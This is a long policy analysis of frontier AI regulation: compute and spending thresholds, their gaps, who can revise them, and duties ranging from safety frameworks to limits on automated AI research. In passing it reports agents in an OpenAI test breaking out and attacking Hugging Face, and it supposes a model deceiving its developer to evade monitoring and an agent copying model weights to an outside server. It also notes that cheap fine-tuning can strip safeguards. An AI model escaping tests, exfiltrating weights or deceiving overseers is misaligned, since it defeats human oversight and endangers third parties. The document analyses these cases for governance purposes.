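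Compute also predicted capability fairly well when lawmakers chose it. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes a strong correlation between the two for a given type of model. According to Caputo (2025), this meant regulators could roughly predict the next advance and prepare for it by watching who was assembling the resources for a larger run. But Caputo also saw growing evidence that making the main training run larger was yielding smaller gains, which would undermine rules that relied on that pattern.

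Heim and Koessler proposed compute as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely, not as a measure of danger. Tests of each model would then determine what precautions it needed. This is a sound use of an imperfect measure, provided that the filter misses few dangerous models.

### What the count leaves out

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that smaller models kept overtaking larger ones. At the time, she led a research laboratory at Cohere, an AI developer with an interest in where the thresholds were set. But later developments have supported much of her technical argument.

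**Computation spent on answering.** In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. It does better on many tasks when it works for longer, but the law doesn't count this extra computation because it happens after training. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, that beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. They also ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents, suggests that they aren't.

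**Distillation.** A developer can transfer much of a large "teacher" model's ability to a small "student" by training the student on the teacher's answers. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above generates a trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 8 × 10^23 operations. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on this text and 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text takes about 2 × 10^24 more. The total is about 2.8 × 10^24, which is below both the European and American thresholds even if the law counts the computation used to generate the teacher's text, as the Commission's guidelines do.

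The student would exceed the thresholds only if the law also counted the teacher's training. California's definition counts later changes to an existing model, but a student is a new model, so the teacher's training probably doesn't count. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in its original 2025 bill by covering models distilled from a frontier model. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that the bill covered these smaller models if they cost at least $5 million to build. That minimum would include a serious commercial effort but exclude cheaper copies.

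**Modification by another company.** Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. The rule spares the many businesses that adapt a model to their own documents or customers. But for a model trained with 1.15 × 10^26 operations, a third is about 3.8 × 10^25, as much as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. Training that Llama model on 100 million tokens of harmful examples, which could remove many of its safeguards, would take about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth as much.

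So the one-third rule covers a company that has practically built a new model, but not one that has made an existing model dangerous. California's law has the same gap for a different reason. To be a frontier developer, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to cross the law's threshold, so a company that strips the safeguards from a downloaded frontier model is not covered. The California Legislature's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have gone further by covering some fine-tuned models, if the fine-tuning exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. But it too would have missed cheap tampering. A better test would be whether the company had removed safeguards or added a dangerous ability, although officials would find that harder to judge than compute or cost.

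**Disputes over what to count.** Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy. A law must specify whether the repeated work counts twice toward the threshold, and whether an experiment that didn't improve the model counts. If models eventually keep learning while customers use them, much of their ordinary operation could count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a covered model that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer uses to build an equally capable model below the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them just under the threshold.

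The Commission already allows a wide margin for honest error, accepting compute estimates with a 30% margin. For the example model before reinforcement learning, this gives a range of 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26, which includes the American threshold.

### How a fixed line goes out of date

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 15 months, and would take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. A 2024 estimate by Ho and others implied a gain of a little under threefold a year, which would still reduce the compute needed to about 3.5 × 10^25 operations after one year.

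The threshold can also become too broad as chips get cheaper and more companies can afford 10^26 operations. A fixed threshold can therefore cover a growing number of ordinary developers while missing some of the most capable models. Changing it can solve only one of these problems at a time. Raising it exempts more ordinary developers but misses more of the efficient models, and lowering it does the opposite.

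This appears to have already happened. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Many used considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

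Kaplan also said that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. This weakens one of the main arguments for using compute, that outsiders can verify it. They can if they have the developer's records, but people relying on public information overestimated the compute of one of the most closely watched companies in the industry.

The finding affects each law differently:

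- **California's SB 53.** One model above the line is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and the law has no provision for that status to lapse. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26. But duties that attach to each frontier model, such as publishing a report when the model comes out, don't extend to the company's other models. Anthropic could stop testing a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without breaking those provisions.
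- **The New York and Illinois laws.** They use the same line, so they have the same gap. The Illinois audit doesn't close it, because a framework that deals only with frontier models gives the auditor nothing to check for the rest.
- **The July version of the FRONTIER Act.** The bill would require a framework that applies to each of the developer's frontier models, again with 10^26 as the line. A large developer would come under the law because of its biggest model and could leave the others out of its framework.
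- **The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.** This 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has the most to lose, because it relies entirely on a 10^26 line for each model. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 could go on sale without the government evaluation that is the bill's main purpose.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it should still cover many of these models, though Kaplan did not publish a figure for each one. At a sixfold annual gain, the EU will soon have the same problem, and its power to designate models will then matter more than its threshold.

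The more serious gap in the American laws is their treatment of newcomers. Anthropic has tested and reported on its models voluntarily for years, and its biggest training runs may keep it covered. But a company that trains a frontier model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and has never used more on any model, would not be a frontier developer under SB 53, whatever its revenue.

A lower threshold would cover these companies but also many others. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on November 30 to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations, saying it was about 100 times below the level of leading models and could give well-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's article, published four days later, shows that many leading models are much closer to 10^25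 than Sacks thought. His concern about small companies is still reasonable, because a run of that size costs about $14 million by the same arithmetic as before, and a startup can raise that much.

### Revenue, spending and measured capability

**Revenue** is easy to check because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. A revenue test also spares startups and universities. But a company can train a powerful model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, an AI company, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without offering a product. California's test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales rise sharply in January could remain below the threshold until the following January. California counts the revenue of affiliates because companies might otherwise try to avoid the test by placing a model in a subsidiary with little income.

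**Research spending** is closer than revenue to the activity that creates the risk. According to the Reason Foundation, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a much higher threshold of $1 billion a year spent on developing broadly capable AI. Their sample text covers companies that spent this much last year or plan to this year, which removes most of the delay in a revenue test.

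A spending test doesn't depend on which training method a company uses, so a large laboratory stays covered even if its algorithms become more efficient. But the test will miss a small team that distills a strong model or removes the safeguards from a published one. Spending is also easier than revenue to relabel. A company that sells cloud services might describe part of its research as general engineering, or pay an outside firm to do the research. The July FRONTIER Act makes the first tactic harder by defining spending broadly, to include money for training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. But under this definition, a company just below the threshold could cross it by spending more on safety tests.

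Basing coverage on **measured capability** addresses the danger directly. A law could cover any model that passes a certain test of hacking or of knowledge useful for biological weapons, whatever the model cost. The EU's AI Act partly takes this approach. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models rather than by a fixed number. The Center wants Congress to have CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, develop a US definition that would change as capabilities do.

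But officials can measure a capability only once it exists, which may be after training has caused harm. Test results also depend on the tools, time and number of agents the testers use. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under the law. This is a decisive objection to using capability as the only trigger, because regulators currently depend on developers for most of what they know. The objection is much weaker if the company is already covered on other grounds and has to run the tests anyway.

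Developers are discussing pretraining loss as a measure for limiting the pace of AI progress. It measures how badly a raw model predicts text, before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If a law used it to decide which models to cover, it would catch a model that reached the frontier through more efficient pretraining, which a compute threshold may miss. But it would not register any improvement from reinforcement learning, whereas the American thresholds at least count the compute used for that stage. Officials would also have to make every company measure loss on the same hidden text, since scores on different texts aren't comparable and a developer could train on a text it knew in advance.

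### Regulating the company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan favor spending as a trigger because they want to regulate the company rather than each model. Under their proposal, a characteristic of the company, such as its spending, decides whether the law applies, and the duties then cover everything the company does that might create severe risks. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office.

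One argument for regulating AI developers as whole companies, rather than model by model, is that they resemble banks more than drug makers. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's product can become unsafe overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, so American law supervises many financial companies as a whole. AI developers keep changing their models and run them continuously on their own computers, so their products can also become unsafe after release.

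Some risks don't come from a particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has some. Both could pass under a rule that requires each model to be assessed separately.

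The Hugging Face attack supports their argument. A regulator supervising OpenAI could have asked about the test without first establishing how much compute had gone into the company's research prototype. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, although SB 53 already covers OpenAI as a company, state officials said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Covering a company is of little use if the law's duties apply only in narrow circumstances.

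A company-wide rule misses small developers that are dangerous. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that this might require more legislation. That future is getting closer because the compute needed for a given capability is falling rapidly.

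But the approach would solve most of the problem shown by Kaplan's figures. California could keep its present trigger and extend the duties to every general-purpose model that a covered company develops, with lighter treatment for models clearly weaker than those already available. The law would then cover Anthropic's models below 10^26 operations because Anthropic developed them. California would still need a separate test for newcomers, such as one based on spending.

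### Combining the tests

Most recent laws and bills use more than one test, and how they combine the tests matters as much as the thresholds. A company can avoid coverage by failing a single test if the law requires it to meet all of them, but if meeting any one is enough, the law can still cover a company that fails the others.

The July FRONTIER Act takes the first approach. To be a large frontier developer, a company must have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that had raised $10 billion from investors but had no revenue would not qualify. For very large developers, the bill raises the thresholds to $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

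A California bill from December 2026 shows how a compute threshold can weaken a spending threshold. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would restrict how the biggest companies use AI in their own research. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it covers companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but they warn that only research on models above 10^25 counts toward the $1 billion. A company could therefore avoid the law by moving research to smaller models, even if it spent just as much. Startups outside the law could also do research with a covered company's models and pass back the results, they write. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

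The EU comes closest to the second approach, since a model can enter the strictest tier either by crossing the compute threshold or by the Commission's decision. This is the better design for a technology that changes quickly, because most companies can tell from the threshold in advance where they stand, and the Commission can still designate a model that nobody expected. Developers below the threshold face some uncertainty, which the Act's list of criteria reduces but can't remove.

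### Who can update the trigger

Any number in these laws will need revision. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment from the Institute for Law & AI, warned California that exact numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete. The laws and bills give the power to revise them to very different bodies:

| Law or bill | Main trigger | Who can change it |
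|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest tier | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with most duties for companies above $500 million in revenue | The state legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties based on revenue and AI spending | A Commerce Department official, who can only raise the numbers |
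| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10^26 operations | The Energy Secretary proposes a change and Congress must approve it |

The Commission has the most useful power, which is to raise or lower the threshold. The Act requires it to consider more efficient algorithms and hardware. Changing the threshold still takes months, because Parliament and the member states have time to object.

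California's legislators considered a similar approach and rejected it. Earlier versions of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million instead of $500 million and let the attorney general adjust the definition of a large developer, according to a California Assembly analysis. Now the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and its first report is due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is and whether anyone besides the developer can verify it. These criteria favor compute and revenue over measured capability, but the department's recommendations must also keep the definition of a frontier model in step with the actual frontier. After Kaplan's disclosure, it would be hard to argue that the 10^26 threshold still matches that frontier.

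The governor's office may want more than a new threshold. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the office's November recommendations as calling for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. Taken literally, this would drop the size test for those standards, and the legislature would have to decide how much to require of a company with ten employees.

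The federal bills are harder to correct. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, both houses of Congress would have to approve a new definition by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and set them at the level that best captured the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, but could only raise them, according to the bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website. If dangerous capabilities became available at 2 × 10^25 operations, the official could publish that finding but could not lower the threshold. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

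Raising the compute threshold over time makes sense if the law is meant to follow the frontier, since the largest training runs will probably keep growing. But training a model with a given dangerous capability takes less compute every year, so a law meant to catch dangerous models would need to lower its threshold. A law that uses a single threshold for both purposes will serve one of them badly.

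Congress could authorize the official to raise or lower the numbers, but it would have to do so explicitly. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, and it expects clear authorization from Congress for decisions of major economic importance. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses both as constraints on how an agency could define the term. If an agency stretched an outdated definition to cover a new kind of model, the first company it tried to include would probably sue.

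## What developers can be required to do

The duties in current laws and bills range from publishing a document to keeping a training run within an official limit, and heavier duties leave developers less to decide for themselves. The American state laws mostly let developers choose their own safety measures and hold them to what they wrote. The strongest federal bills, and a California bill introduced on December 7, 2026, would let officials decide what is safe enough, or how fast a company may build more capable models.

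### Rules on plans, methods and results

"Management-Based Regulation" (Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a company's work that they control. A method rule prescribes a procedure, such as heating milk to 72°C for 15 seconds. A result rule sets an outcome, such as a maximum number of bacteria in the milk, and lets the dairy decide how to achieve it. A plan rule requires the company to study its own hazards and write down how it will control them. Under American seafood and meat rules from the 1990s, for example, the processor identifies the points where contamination could occur, sets a limit for each one, and monitors it.

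A method rule works if companies are similar enough for one procedure to suit them all, and a result rule works if officials can measure the result. Coglianese and Lazer recommended plan rules for industries where neither is true. Frontier AI is close to that description, because training methods change quickly and the results that matter most are rare disasters. Even a record of 20 frontier model releases without a catastrophe would not let officials tell a careful developer from a reckless one. At 95% confidence, that record is still compatible with a 14% chance of catastrophe from each release, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05.

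A developer can satisfy a plan rule with a poor plan. A law might require developers to describe how they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. One developer could promise to withhold any model that helps untrained people make a biological weapon in a trial conducted by outsiders. Another could write that senior managers will consider all relevant test results. Both would comply. A food company has a commercial reason to write a strict safety plan, since customers avoid brands that have made people ill. An AI developer has less reason to do so, because it loses sales by delaying a release and would bear only part of the losses from a catastrophe.

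### Publishing a safety framework

The lightest duty is to publish safety information. LawAI explains that transparency laws of this kind call for two types of document, a safety framework for the company and a model card for each release that includes information about what the model can do. California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover about ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its protection of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The developer breaches the law if it publishes nothing, skips a topic or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but it can probably comply by addressing every topic vaguely.

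Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to nearly every developer of a general-purpose model. The developer must keep technical documentation for the AI Office on how the model was trained and tested, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. A missing document is easy to identify as a breach, but a developer can meet all these duties even if its model is unsafe.

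A regulator can make a weak plan harder to write by specifying what the plan must contain. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, posted on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which the official would review every year. For example, the official could require each framework to name a test for each dangerous capability and state the result at which the developer must act.

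### Following the framework

SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish, as the New York and Illinois laws do. Whether a developer has violated this requirement depends on how precisely it worded its promises. If it promised to test every model before release for the ability to help with biological weapons, one missed test is a violation. If it promised "appropriate" testing, a prosecutor would have to prove that no reasonable reading of the word fits what the company did. Clear commitments therefore carry more legal risk, which gives developers an incentive to write vague ones.

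Developers can also change their commitments. SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act both give a developer 30 days after a significant change to publish its reasons. Under that wording, a company could drop a test on June 1, release a model on June 2 and explain the change on July 1. The company would have violated its framework only if it had promised not to make such changes. A better rule would require the explanation before the change takes effect.

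The EU goes further for models that pose systemic risk. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into detailed commitments. A company that signs it must define levels of risk in advance, justify them, and continue with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable by its own criteria. It must also give the AI Office its safety framework. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies with Article 55 in another adequate way. The developer still proposes how safe its model should be, though officials can challenge the proposal.

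### Reporting incidents

Incident reports cover events that have already happened, so a developer can't satisfy the reporting duty with a well-written plan. How much officials learn depends largely on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The July FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights would count, as would any loss of control. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but agents that broke out of a test and attacked another company would probably qualify.

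Both texts also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Both exclude tests designed to provoke such deception, which is reasonable because developers would otherwise have to report their successful experiments. The exclusion would not apply to a test designed to measure hacking, like the one OpenAI ran in July 2026, because such a test is not designed to provoke deception.

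California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's amended law allows 72 hours, as the July FRONTIER Act would. Under the EU code, the limit ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. A deadline also needs a clear starting point. In OpenAI's case, a 72-hour deadline could have expired on June 30, around July 7 or on July 23, depending on whether it ran from the first alert, the discovery of the intrusion or the day the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

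### Submitting to outside assessment

A developer breaches an assessment duty by failing to hire an assessor, hiring one with a conflict of interest or withholding what the assessor needs. How much the duty improves safety depends on the standard the assessor uses to judge the developer's conduct. In Illinois, the yearly auditor uses the developer's own framework, so a developer that keeps every promise in a weak framework should get a good report.

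The July FRONTIER Act would use both kinds of comparison. Large developers would be audited yearly against their own frameworks. For the very largest, a licensed verifier would also assess whether the framework, governance and safeguards were adequate. The EU code generally requires outside evaluators to test a model that poses systemic risk, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. California's AB 1, introduced on the same day as the compute bill, would expand SB 53 to include evaluators who work inside the company (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). The SAFE AI draft would give that role to government employees.

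### Meeting someone else's standard

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, similarly prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That version covered developers that had spent a total of $100 million on training frontier models, along with anyone who bought the full rights to such a model, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *The RAISE Act*. The amendments that Governor Hochul negotiated removed the prohibition.

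Reasonable care comes from the law of negligence. A common test compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. At $13 million a life, roughly the figure that American transport officials use, the expected harm is $130 million. A safeguard that costs $20 million and halves the chance would prevent $65 million of expected harm, so a developer that left it out would have failed to take reasonable care. In practice nobody knows the chance that precisely, and a court would also consider what other developers do. The standard can become stricter as safeguards improve, without any change to the law, but a developer may not learn exactly what it requires until a judge decides a case.

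The July FRONTIER Act uses a more lenient comparison. Verifiers would ask whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. If the model above would bring $10 billion in benefits, it would pass easily without the $20 million safeguard. The test therefore allows more risk for more valuable models. Federal regulations could also require verifiers to ask about cheap safeguards, but the definition itself doesn't.

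A draft that senators were negotiating in September would have imposed a general duty of care on AI companies, according to a Reuters story cited by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under the SAFE AI draft, officials would instead write safety standards that models must meet. If a standard is specific, such as a required way of isolating agents during tests, a breach is clearer, but it is also easier to comply while missing the standard's purpose. For example, a developer could isolate its agents exactly as prescribed and still give them a login that works outside the test environment. Negligence law would cover the careless login, so a general duty and specific standards work better together than either does alone.

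### Limits on training and automated research

The most demanding duties limit AI development itself. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing" automated AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given capability level appears in a country or worldwide. Advocates of pacing worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Capabilities could then grow faster than people can test them or build safeguards.

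The SAFE AI draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, require a developer to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require a specified level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

The draft includes limits on capability growth and limits on inputs such as training compute. To limit capability growth, CAISI might forbid a developer from more than doubling, within six months, the length of the software tasks its models can complete. A developer can't be sure how capable a model will be before training it, so it would have to pause and test at intervals or risk discovering a breach only after creating the model. A limit on inputs is easier to check in advance, but a fixed limit would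 allow more capable models every year as training became more efficient.

The oversight requirement needs detail too. A researcher could technically meet it by approving 500 experiments a day on an AI system's recommendation. A useful rule would specify which decisions a person must make, what information that person needs and how much work one person can supervise.

**California's SB 27**, Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, contains two direct limits, both starting on April 1, 2027. Lifland and colleagues describe the first as a cap on the share of a company's compute it may use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank. The cap would force most companies to cut back at first, but it would not set a lasting ceiling on research, because the amount allowed grows with a company's total compute. If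 lawmakers chose 50%, a company able to perform 10^27 operations a month could use 5 × 10^26 of them for research, and if it doubled its capacity to serve more customers, it could use twice as much compute for research.

The second limit is a delay before a company can use a new model to speed up its own frontier research. Meanwhile, the company could still train the model, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the delay a "waiting period." The bill doesn't specify its length. If it were three months, a company that finished a model on March 1 could use it for this research from June 1, but any later change to the weights would restart the delay. Outside startups could use the model for AI research immediately, so the companies that built the strongest models would be among the last to use them for that purpose.

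The bill would also require monthly reports on how developers divide their compute among reducing risks, research and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could set further limits on the pace of progress or a minimum share of compute for safety. Lifland and colleagues want the bill to pass and think it might gain a year, an estimate they call quite optimistic. But independent checks of the compute figures would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Developers could also choose how to measure their operations, and a company with several kinds of chip could assign them to make its research share look as small as possible.

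White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Becker argues AI companies are competing too fast for safety checks to keep up. Mowshowitz supports the bill because he thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away. A year earlier, he would not have endorsed a bill like it because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. That risk remains, and much of the bill's effect is undecided because its percentage cap is still blank. A low cap could stop useful research along with dangerous research, while a high one might change nothing.

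Critics often object that limits in one country would let others, particularly China, catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies learn from American models and might steal American methods, so slower progress in the United States would slow China too. This argument is plausible for companies that copy, but less so for those doing original research. It supports a temporary domestic limit better than a permanent one.

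AB 1 would lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25 operations and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. SB 11 would go further than AB 1 or SB 27. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, and Mowshowitz identifies SB 11 as the bill that would impose it. AB 1, SB 11 and SB 27 are all proposals, and lawmakers may change them considerably.

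The laws and bills differ most in who decides whether a model is safe enough:

| Law or bill | Its most demanding safety duty | Who decides what is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended law | Follow a published framework | The developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Follow the framework and have a yearly audit | The developer |
| EU AI Act, strictest tier | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | The developer at first, but the Commission can disagree |
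| SB 1047 (vetoed) and the RAISE Act as first passed | Avoid unreasonable risks | A court |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Submit to verification of safeguards, for the largest developers | A licensed verifier, under federal regulations |
| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval before release | A federal regulator |
| SAFE AI draft | Meet government standards and any limits on development | A federal regulator |
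| California's SB 27 | Stay within limits on AI research | The legislature and the Office of Emergency Services |

### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a company in California plans to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. Its revenue last year was $2 billion. Its staff will use the model for three months, and then the company will sell access in the United States and Europe. The company has signed the EU code. Suppose also that Congress has passed the SAFE AI draft unchanged, that its definitions cover this model, and that the 18-month wait for most of its measures is over.

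**Training.** The run will last 90 days at a steady pace, so it will pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after four and a half days. The Commission's guidelines expect the company to estimate compute before a large run, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will pass the threshold. Under the code, it then has four weeks to finalize its framework, and it must run lighter tests at points during development that it has chosen.

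In California, the company becomes a frontier developer when it starts the run, because it intends to exceed 10^26 operations. Its revenue makes it a large frontier developer, so it must have a published framework. It doesn't have to tell the state that the run has begun. Under the SAFE AI draft, if CAISI had set limits on compute or capability growth, the company would also have to obey them.

The SAFE AI draft has its greatest effect on the three months of internal use. Before the company's staff could start using the model, government evaluators would test it and the company would have to fix any failure to meet federal standards. If the staff then used the model to automate research, CAISI could require human oversight of that work.

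The position on internal use is less certain under EU law. The AI Act's recitals exempt some purely internal uses but add that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals help courts interpret the law but do not themselves create duties. The code of practice is clearer, because a company that signs it promises to keep using a model only while it considers the risk acceptable.

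California requires the company to follow its own procedure for reviewing risks before it uses the model extensively. The company must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use, usually every three months. If the company uses the model internally for three months before releasing it, the first summary that mentions the model could arrive in the same week as the public release.

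Suppose that in the second month an agent copies the model's weights to an outside server, and nobody is hurt. The EU code treats this as a serious cybersecurity breach and requires a report within five days. California would require a report only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the copying itself caused no death or injury. The SAFE AI draft also requires incident reports, and government evaluators already inside the company might notice the copying themselves.

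Before a model goes on sale in Europe, its developer must complete a full risk assessment. The developer must also have its documentation ready, publish a summary of the training data and give the AI Office a detailed report on the model's risks and safeguards, but it doesn't need permission to release the model. California's SB 53 requires the developer to publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and describes the role of any outside evaluators. If those assessments show that the model is dangerous, SB 53 prevents the release only if the developer's own framework does. Under the SAFE AI draft, evaluators would test the model again before release, and the Secretary of Commerce could block it.

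### The case for starting with disclosure

Detailed rules can go out of date quickly, so AEI argues for starting with disclosure. A method rule written in 2023 might have focused on what a single chatbot would say to a user and missed hundreds of agents working together. Once a rule is in force, companies spend money complying with it, and officials may be slow to admit that it no longer helps.

The tests are immature. OpenAI's hacking test, for example, gave very different results under ChatGPT's usual conditions. A law requiring a passing score would have to specify the instructions, tools and number of agents, and the developer could then train the model for exactly those conditions. Published frameworks let officials compare several approaches before choosing one to require.

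The main reply is that disclosure lets developers decide how safe to be. A company can honestly report weak safeguards, and competition may leave it little choice but to keep them weak. According to White, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who supports SB 27, says companies largely neglect basic safety practices because they fear falling behind. If he is right, publication alone won't help much, because each company will see that its rivals are neglecting safety too. A common standard would let all of them take precautions without falling behind one another.

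Companies that favor regulation still have an interest in how strict it is. Amodei (2026) wrote in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. A month earlier, Politico had published a draft federal bill that his company, Anthropic, was circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. Hashim's article is an opinion piece, but the draft is a reason not to let developers decide which of their promises become law.

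The argument for disclosure is strongest where nobody yet knows what works, such as measuring whether a model would deceive its developer. It is weaker for precautions that computer security experts already understand. Congress or a state could now require isolated test environments, prompt responses to alerts or limits on which logins an agent can use, because none of these depends on a reliable test of a model's intentions. They could ask for disclosure on the rest. The disclosures would need a review date so that a temporary lack of standards doesn't become permanent.

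### Whether federal law should override state duties

Congress can preempt, or override, state law by saying so in a statute. In May 2025, the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1 in July. Later proposals were narrower. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized" under the draft. The draft would have let state attorneys general enforce the federal version.

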